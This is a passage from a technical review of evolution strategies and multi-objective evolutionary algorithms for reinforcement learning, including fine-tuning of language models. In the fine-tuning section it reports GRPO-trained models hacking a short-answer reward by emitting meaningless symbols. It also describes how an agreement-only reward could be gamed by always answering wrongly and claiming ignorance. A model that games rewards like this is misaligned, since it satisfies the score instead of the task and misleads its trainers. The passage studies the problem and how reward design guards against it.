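The algorithm maximises $J_\sigma$, and the policy that maximises $J_\sigma$ may not be the best policy under $F$. Suppose $F$ has a peak of height 10 and width 0.1 and, far from it, a plateau of height 3 and width 4. With $\sigma = 1$, most perturbed copies of a policy at the centre of the peak fall outside it, so the smoothed score there is only about 0.4. The smoothed score at the centre of the plateau is about 2.9, so $J_\sigma$ is highest on the plateau.

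The peak has the higher smoothed score only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.13. But a search with perturbations that small will rarely find the peak unless it starts close to it. One could start with a large $\sigma$ and shrink it, though Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting $\sigma$ and kept it fixed.

A preference for plateaus is useful when the deployed policy will undergo small disturbances, for example if an engineer stores its parameters at lower precision. It is harmful when success requires exact parameters. Maximising the smoothed score can even lead to a policy that fails. Suppose $F$ equals 1 for any $\theta$ between −2 and 2, except in a gap of width 0.1 around 0, where it equals 0. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed score is highest at exactly $\theta = 0$. Perturbed copies of that policy average 0.91, but the policy itself scores 0. A good average among the copies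 therefore doesn't establish that a policy meets a safety limit, so the unperturbed policy needs its own test.

The important factor is how narrow a range of parameters achieves the goal. A robot that must stop within a millimetre of its charger has a precise goal, but a large network may achieve it with a wide range of parameter values.

Salimans and colleagues also replaced the scores with their ranks, so that one lucky copy couldn't dominate an update. This changes the objective again, and the search no longer follows the gradient of the average score. If the other copies score 3, a copy that scores 10 has the same influence as one that scores 3.1.

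### Robots and video games in 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether this simple method could compete with standard reinforcement learning. Its main attraction was that it is easy to run on many machines. If every machine knows the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct all the perturbations, so each machine needs to send only its score rather than the whole gradient that policy-gradient methods require.

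With evolution strategies, a simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine, about as long as with other methods. With 1,440 cores, it took 10 minutes.

The evolution strategy usually needed more experience than the gradient-based methods it was compared with. On 51 Atari games, it used 1 billion frames per game, while A3C, an actor-critic method, used 320 million. It did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. The two methods used similar amounts of computation, because an evolution strategy needs neither backpropagation (the backward pass that computes a network's gradient) nor a value network. On simulated robots, to match the final performance of TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, the evolution strategy needed 7.9 times as much experience on a two-legged walker and 6.9 times as much on a hopping robot, but only 0.3 times as much on a swimmer.

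Episode length helps explain when each method does well. A policy gradient sums one random term per action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy draws its noise once per episode, so the corresponding variance term doesn't grow with episode length. Policy-gradient methods usually control the variance by discounting, which can change the goal, as it did for the robot that chose a risky shortcut to its charger. An evolution strategy can score the undiscounted outcome directly.

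But it can't make success more common. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the evolution strategy scored 0. On some other games, perturbed networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, until Salimans and colleagues changed the architecture to make the policies more varied.

### Fine-tuning language models

These networks were small. Lorenc and Neruda (2025) trained networks with up to about 2.5 million parameters in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, using 300 parallel workers for each run. Language models have billions of parameters, and most researchers assumed that random perturbations would fail at that scale.

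In 2025, the first successful experiments using evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of large language models used a population of 30. The main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Across Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the average improvement over the model before fine-tuning was 36.4%, compared with 21.3% for GRPO and 17.9% for PPO. The evolution strategy usually needed less than a fifth as many scored answers as GRPO and PPO to reach the same accuracy, the reverse of what Salimans and colleagues had found.

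A second task rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing a few meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy used no such penalty and did not do this in any of its four runs.

Smoothing may explain this apparent resistance to reward hacking. If a hack works only at one exact setting of the parameters, the perturbed copies around it score badly and the search moves away. But a policy that always writes nonsense could be just as robust to small perturbations as one that always writes good answers. Four runs on one task are also weak evidence that evolution strategies resist reward hacking in general.

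Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, show why the choice of reward still matters. They wanted models to recognise which questions they can answer. Each perturbed copy receives a factual question and, in a separate conversation, is asked whether it knows the answer. The reward depends on both replies:

| Factual answer | Claims to know it | Reward |
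|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 2 |
| Correct | No | 1 |
| Incorrect | No | 1 |
| Incorrect | Yes | 0 |

Park and colleagues warn that rewarding only agreement between the two replies would encourage reward hacking, because a model could earn the full reward by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance. Their reward is an equally weighted sum of correctness and agreement, so this strategy earns only 1.

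The statistic used to measure self-knowledge is 0 if a model's claims to know something do not predict its accuracy, and around 1 if they are moderately informative. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the statistic rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), and factual accuracy rose from 36% to 51%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the statistic rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while accuracy fell by one percentage point.

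Park and colleagues chose an evolution strategy because backpropagation can't compute gradients across separate conversations. That limit applies to differentiating the reward itself, which a policy gradient doesn't do, so the goal doesn't strictly require an evolution strategy. An evolution strategy is more convenient, though, because it needs only one score for each copy of the model, however many conversations go into that score.

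### Does the noise grow with the number of parameters?

Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of the problem matters more to evolution strategies than the size of the network. Feeding a model two copies of every input, for example, doubles its parameters but doesn't make the task harder. They were answering the usual objection that a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost certainly useless. They acknowledged that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

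Dailey and colleagues put numbers on the objection. Like most recent work on language models, they subtract the population's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. If the score is locally linear, an update then moves a distance $\alpha$ along the true gradient, on average. It also moves in irrelevant directions, by about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

for $d$ parameters and a population of $N$. With 30 copies, this noise is 0.2 times the useful movement for two parameters, 5.8 times for a thousand and about 15,000 times for 7 billion.

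*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from a similar argument that applying the method directly to a language model is "ineffective and unstable", and proposes searching a smaller space that contains task-relevant directions. But Dailey and colleagues find that the direct method works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. For most of the training, almost every perturbed copy did worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. The same happened with an image classifier of only 60,000 parameters, trained from random initial values.

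Evolution strategies can improve a model even when every perturbed copy scores worse than the original, as long as some copies score better than others. Salimans and colleagues had thought that some copies must beat the original. Suppose a model solves 70% of its puzzles, one copy solves 61%, and a copy with the opposite perturbation solves 59%. Both copies are worse than the original, but the difference between them still favours the first direction. In a space with so many dimensions, all random perturbations have almost the same length and do roughly the same general damage. Subtracting the average score removes the effect of that damage and leaves the differences between copies.

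The update avoids most of the damage because it is short. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and with the settings in these experiments the update was about 9% as long as a perturbation. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update causes less than 1% of the damage seen in a typical perturbed copy.

Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the parent but slower learning. A language model's accuracy jumps about erratically when its parameters change by tiny amounts, and these jumps hide the difference between good and bad directions. Larger perturbations suffer more from curvature. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the jumps and $Q$ the matrix of curvatures, the best size in the quadratic model of Dailey and colleagues is

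$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2s^2}{\text{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\text{tr}(Q^2)$ is the sum of the squared curvatures. The number of parameters matters only through this sum, and a direction along which the score is flat adds nothing to it. The objection is right that the update is nearly all noise, but its conclusion is wrong if most of that noise is in flat directions.

There is good evidence that this is true of pretrained language models. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that adjusting a small number of randomly chosen combinations of parameters can work about as well as adjusting every parameter. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many small changes to pretrained weights improve performance on particular tasks.

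Larger models may even need fewer copies. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Cutting the population from 64 copies to 16 lowered the final training reward by 0.035 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.005 for 1.5 billion and 0.003 for 3 billion.

These results all concern models that pretraining had already made competent, so they give little reason to expect that 30 copies could train a large network from scratch on a hard task. The search also takes a lot of compute. In the Sudoku experiment, 30 copies each answered 800 puzzles per round for 500 rounds, a total of 12 million answers.

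### Ties and very small populations

A pass-or-fail reward creates another problem, because two copies can get the same number of answers right. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, test perturbations in opposite pairs, where a tie contributes nothing to the update. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of questions correctly and each copy sees $B$ questions, the probability of a tie is roughly

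$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often the two copies are right or wrong on the same questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 47% of questions correctly, with 16 questions per copy, the formula gives 0.19, and Cho and Han measured 0.19. Ties become more common as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, which is the smooth version of what happened with the step at 0 when $\sigma$ was too small.

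With two pairs, both would tie in only about 4% of rounds, yet training still collapsed. Cho and Han traced this to dividing by the standard deviation. With only two numbers, this always gives plus and minus the same amount, so a difference due to one lucky answer causes as big a step as a large, real difference. Without this normalisation, training with two pairs stopped collapsing for all three model sizes on both tasks, although the smallest model still didn't improve on mathematics. Ba and colleagues found that normalisation helped in their runs, so the harm is probably limited to very small populations.

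### Replications and forgetting

Later comparisons with GRPO were less favourable to evolution strategies than the first. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were about four points or less, but on Countdown a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 15.2% with the evolution strategy and 37.6% with GRPO. However, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the evolution strategy was ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The ranking seems to depend on the model, the task and how carefully each method was tuned.

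Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and counted two kinds of success. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and tested on six benchmarks, the averages were:

| Training | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |

Neither method dominates the other. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already work, which helps on a single try but can make rarer correct solutions harder to find. The evolution strategy's gains are uneven, and its single-try average for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 60.1% to 59.6%.

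The more serious criticism is that the noise in irrelevant directions accumulates. Hoy and colleagues model it as a random walk, in which the squared distance from the original parameters after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With their settings, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the model by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same training.

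Those directions are flat for the task in training, but other abilities may depend on them. Abdi and colleagues found that when they trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best level. The decline continued after 200 rounds, when most of the useful learning was over. With GRPO, the score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in turn. General knowledge scores fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but ended at 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

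Ba and colleagues dispute that large movements necessarily cause forgetting. Their models moved more than 40 times as far as models trained with GRPO and generally kept their other abilities. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, since that study used 200 training examples and tested only one earlier ability. Overfitting may well have contributed, but Hoy and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both findings. A model can drift some distance without harm, but its general abilities suffer beyond that. In their experiments, performance on earlier tasks stayed fairly stable with 100 rounds per task but clearly fell with 300.

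If so, an owner can limit forgetting by limiting the drift, but this requires scoring more copies. In the simple linear model, progress is proportional to $\alpha T$. Reaching the same point with half the drift then takes four times as many scored copies, whether through larger populations or through more and smaller steps.

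## Evolving a population of policies towards the Pareto front

An evolution strategy improves one policy according to one score, so an owner with several objectives has to combine them before the search starts. An evolutionary algorithm can avoid this by keeping many policies and comparing their value vectors directly. It varies the policies at random, discards the ones that compare badly, and repeats.

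An evolutionary algorithm can compare two policies by dominance alone. The alley, at (4, 4), dominates a footpath at (2, 3) because it is both faster and safer. Checking this requires no derivatives, and it requires no weights because it never trades speed against safety. Changing the units of speed wouldn't affect the result. The achievable set doesn't have to be convex, because the comparison involves only the two points and not the line between them. A lexicographic comparison doesn't need derivatives, weights or convexity either. The algorithm ranks policies by safety and compares their speeds only when they tie on safety, within some tolerance if the values are estimates.

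*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes evolutionary methods as competitive on non-convex and non-differentiable problems, and suitable where there is no gradient information. They can still be slow, because selection can choose only among the policies that random variation produces, and comparing policies doesn't show how to improve the best one.

### NSGA-II

The standard algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced. Each generation has four steps:

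1. Create as many offspring as there are parents, by mixing the parameters of two parents and adding random changes.
2. Pool the parents and offspring and sort them into layers. The first layer contains the undominated policies, the second contains those that would be undominated if the first layer were absent, and so on.
3. Fill the next generation one layer at a time, starting with the first.
4. When a layer doesn't fit, keep the policies in it that have the most empty space around them.

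Suppose there is room for three routes. The parents are the road, alley and park, and the offspring are a ring road, a footpath and a towpath:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Alley | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Park | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Ring road | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Footpath | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Towpath | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first layer exactly fills the next generation, so NSGA-II keeps the alley, even though no weighted sum selects it. If the robot is allowed to randomise, an offspring worth (5, 5) will eventually dominate the alley and push it into the second layer, which is also correct.

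The fourth step uses the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the policies in the layer by their score and measures the gap between each policy's two neighbours as a share of the whole range. A policy's crowding distance is the sum of these shares. The best and worst policies on each objective get an infinite distance, so they come first.

Suppose the city also has two lanes, worth (3, 5) and (5, 3). All five undominated routes are in the first layer, but the population can hold only four. The alley's neighbours are the two lanes, which differ by 2 out of 10 on each objective, so its crowding distance is 0.4. Each lane has a distance of 1.0, so NSGA-II discards the alley. An owner who judges a route by its worse entry would then get 3 instead of 4. If the population could hold only two routes, NSGA-II would keep the road and the park, just as a sweep of the weights does.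 The population must therefore be large enough to cover the front.

Deb and colleagues also handle limits by changing the definition of dominance. A policy that meets every limit beats one that doesn't, and if neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins. With a safety limit of 4, the alley beats the road without a Lagrange multiplier.

### Splitting the problem by weights

MOEA/D (Zhang and Li, 2007) splits a multi-objective problem into many single-objective problems, each with its own weights, and keeps the best policy found so far for each one. It creates a new policy by combining the current policies for two problems with similar weights. The new policy then replaces the current policy for any problem with similar weights on which it scores higher.

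The policies MOEA/D can find depend on how it scores them. With weighted sums, it would keep the road and the park but not the alley. With Chebyshev scores, it would also keep the alley, as long as the weights in one of its sets are nearly equal. Zhang and Li point out that the kinks in the Chebyshev score are not a problem, because MOEA/D never differentiates the score.

MOEA/D also keeps an archive of the undominated policies it finds. The weighted-sum version could therefore still return the alley, but only if random variation happened to produce it.

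Combining similar policies makes sense if similar weights have similar solutions, as Zhang and Li expect. But under weighted sums, similar weights can have dissimilar solutions, as they can for preference-conditioned policies.

### Evolving policies but training them by gradient

*Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) argues that random variation is highly inefficient for neural networks with thousands of parameters. Evolution strategies have fine-tuned models with billions of parameters, but they averaged over many copies of the model and could learn even when every copy was worse than the original. NSGA-II instead keeps or discards each policy separately, so when it discards a poor offspring, it also loses any information about which direction was better.

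The PG-MORL algorithm evolves a population of policies but improves each one with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on a weighted sum of the objectives. It first trains a set of randomly initialised policies with evenly spread weights. In each generation, it uses past training results to predict how much each policy would gain on each objective under various weights. It then trains the combinations of policy and weights that should most improve the front, as measured by hypervolume and by sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring points.

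PG-MORL had the highest hypervolume on five of seven simulated robot tasks. An adapted version of MOEA/D was slightly ahead on the other two, but its fronts had much larger gaps. On a two-legged walker, PG-MORL missed the fastest policies. Training towards those policies stalls for a long time before it improves, so the prediction model predicted no benefit from continuing.

The walker's Pareto-optimal policies also fell into four separate families with different gaits. Averaging the parameters of two policies from the same family usually gave the expected trade-off, with an error below 1% on most tasks. Averaging policies from different families didn't work, which suggests that similar trade-offs can require quite different networks.

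Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, replace the prediction model with multiple-gradient descent, which finds weights that improve every objective at once. To spread the population out, their algorithm divides the space of outcomes into sectors and trains one of the better policies from each. After a third of the training, it devotes half of its effort to filling the largest gaps and extending the ends of the front. Average hypervolumes over six runs, in millions, included:

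| Task | PA2D-MORL | PG-MORL | MOEA/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 5.74 | 4.85 | 4.61 |
| Humanoid | 51.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.74 |

PA2D-MORL had the highest average on all seven tasks, although its lead on the half-cheetah is too small to mean much. Without the gap-filling step, its hypervolume on the walker was 5.32. The adapted MOEA/D also trained its policies with PPO, so these experiments don't measure how much the gradient adds to random variation.

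These hybrids bring back the assumptions that pure selection avoids. The action probabilities have to change smoothly with the parameters, which rules out an ordinary decision tree. Multiple-gradient descent can also stop at a Pareto-stationary policy that isn't Pareto-optimal.

Another limitation is that the method trains on weighted sums, which can't reach the parts of a front that bend inwards. Hu and Luo acknowledge this, but reply that their archive uses dominance and so wouldn't discard a policy found there. This only partly answers the problem, because training still has to produce such a policy. With equal weights, the gradient moves the robot away from the alley, so training may never find one for the archive to keep. Hu and Luo suggest trying Chebyshev scalarisation in future work.

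In *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also consider evolutionary algorithms poorly suited to large networks. They instead train one network to generate a policy's parameters from the owner's weights on the objectives. This method too relies on weighted sums.

### Evolution without gradients

*Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (Hernández and Santana, 2025) tested evolutionary algorithms without any policy gradient on five simulated robots, three with two objectives and two with three objectives. Each algorithm evolved 50 neural networks for 25 or 100 generations and ran ten times. The networks were tiny. One with 17 inputs, 6 outputs and the larger of the two hidden-layer settings has about 200 parameters.

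The comparison included three single-objective algorithms that maximised an equally weighted sum. One was particle swarm optimisation (PSO), in which candidates move towards the best solutions found so far. With the larger network and ten episodes per evaluation, the average hypervolumes were:

| Task and generations | PSO | NSGA-II | SMS-EMOA | SPEA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 0.705 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.717 |
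| Hopper, 100 | 0.744 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.842 |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 0.317 | 0.461 | 0.416 | 0.441 |
| Half-cheetah, 100 | 0.269 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.656 |

Like NSGA-II, SMS-EMOA and SPEA2 are evolutionary algorithms that search for a whole front. All three did better than PSO, especially on the half-cheetah, but on the humanoid PSO and another single-objective algorithm were among the best.

The choice of baseline favors the multi-objective algorithms. PSO aimed for a single trade-off, so one would expect it to have a low hypervolume, and a sweep of several weights would have been a fairer comparison. PSO and the single-objective genetic algorithm did best on the weighted sum itself in the two tasks shown here. Hernández and Santana didn't include a policy-gradient method, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether evolution is competitive with one.

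*MORSE* (Kotecha and del Rio Chanona, 2025) did make that comparison, on supply chains. It used NSGA-II to evolve the parameters of policy networks that decide how much stock to order and how to transport it, with the objectives of higher profit, lower emissions and shorter delivery times. The tests used three simulated supply chains, two with three sites and one with five, under random or seasonal demand. A manager with the whole front could switch policies when circumstances changed, for example when the simulation introduced an emissions tax at step 200 or raised costs by 10%.

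MORSE outperformed CAPQL, the gradient-based method with an entropy bonus, and MONES, an evolution strategy for several objectives. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona plot this result without giving scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They suggest that the other two methods rely more on gradients and can get stuck at local optima. This is plausible for CAPQL but explains less about MONES.

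Their second experiment makes better use of the freedom that comes from selecting policies by comparison. They scored each policy on each objective by its average return over its worst episodes, rather than over all episodes. NSGA-II needs no other change, because it only compares scores.

The same change would alter the robot's choice. A coin toss between road and park averages (5, 5), but it scores 0 on speed in its slowest 10% of deliveries and 0 on safety in its least safe 10%. Its new score is (0, 0), so the alley dominates it. An owner who needs every delivery to go reasonably well would want this result.

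Estimating the worst cases takes many episodes. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona ran 500 for each policy, so a 10% tail would contain only 50. They then compared one randomly chosen policy from the new front with one from the old front over 1,000 simulations each. The new policy had better worst cases on all three objectives. But the difference could be due to the policies coming from different parts of their fronts, so comparing whole fronts would be more convincing.

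### Noisy returns

A policy's value can only be estimated from a finite number of episodes, and errors in the estimates can make a worse policy appear to dominate a better one. Suppose we compare the alley with a back lane worth (3.5, 3.5), and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The alley appears to dominate the lane only 41% of the time. The lane appears to dominate the alley 13% of the time, and otherwise neither appears to dominate the other.

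NSGA-II can make such an error permanent. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn, 2025) explains that an overestimated candidate can stay on the front indefinitely if the algorithm never evaluates it again. For example, if the lane scored (6, 6) by luck, it would eliminate the alley, and no accurately scored route could displace it.

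The obvious remedy is to average several evaluations. With 25 evaluations of each route, the alley appears to dominate the lane 92% of the time. Hernández and Santana averaged over episodes in this way, but doing so for every policy wastes evaluations on poor ones. Budszuhn and colleagues describe several ways to concentrate the evaluations, including giving more to policies in better layers. With three layers and a limit of ten evaluations, policies in the first layer get up to ten, those in the second get up to five, and those in the third aren't re-evaluated.

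Their own method estimates the probability that a candidate really belongs on the front, and uses that probability to decide whether to evaluate the candidate again. It repeatedly resamples the observed scores to estimate how much their average might have varied. If a candidate has only one score, the method uses the spread of errors seen in other candidates.

*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) argues that re-evaluation is less justified than most researchers assume. It mainly analyses single-objective problems and an algorithm with one parent and one offspring. When noise is moderate, finding a truly better solution is often an easier way to correct a lucky score than repeated evaluation, which introduces new errors. This helps less with the lane, because no better route exists that could overtake its score of (6, 6). An owner should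 still run fresh episodes of the final policies before choosing one.

### More objectives

Adding objectives makes dominance less useful, because a policy needs to be best in only one respect to avoid being dominated. Suppose 100 policies have independent random scores on two objectives. Sort them from best to worst on the first. The policy in position $i$ is undominated only if it has the best second score so far, which has probability $1/i$. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore

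$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 5.2.$$

A similar calculation gives about 14 for three objectives, 28 for four and 44 for five. These numbers are usually higher if the objectives conflict. Once most of the population is in the first layer, NSGA-II chooses mainly by crowding distance, which favours policies whose objective values are far from those of other policies, even if they perform no better.

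Crowding distance can also become misleading. With two objectives, a policy's neighbours on speed are also its neighbours on safety, because the undominated policies that are faster are also less safe. This isn't true with three. Suppose a balanced policy is worth (5, 5, 5) and the rest of the layer consists of

$$(5.1, 0, 9),\; (4.9, 9, 0),\; (9, 4.9, 0),\; (0, 5.1, 9),\; (9, 0, 4.9),\; (0, 9, 5.1).$$

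On each objective, the balanced policy's nearest neighbours score 4.9 and 5.1, so its crowding distance is small and NSGA-II discards it first, even though every other policy differs from it by at least 4 on two objectives. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) proposes a "truthful" crowding distance to correct such problems.

Other algorithms replace the crowding distance. SMS-EMOA discards the policy whose removal reduces the hypervolume least. Hypervolume accounts for quality as well as spread, but it becomes slow to compute with many objectives and depends on the reference point. NSGA-III spreads a set of reference directions across the space of outcomes and tries to keep policies close to each. Someone has to choose these directions, as with weights, but a direction with equal parts speed and safety can select the alley.

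Three objectives may be too few for the problem to matter much in practice. On the two three-objective tasks in Hernández and Santana's benchmark, the ordinary NSGA-II ranked first on hypervolume, although its lead over SMS-EMOA, NSGA-III and SPEA2 wasn't statistically significant.
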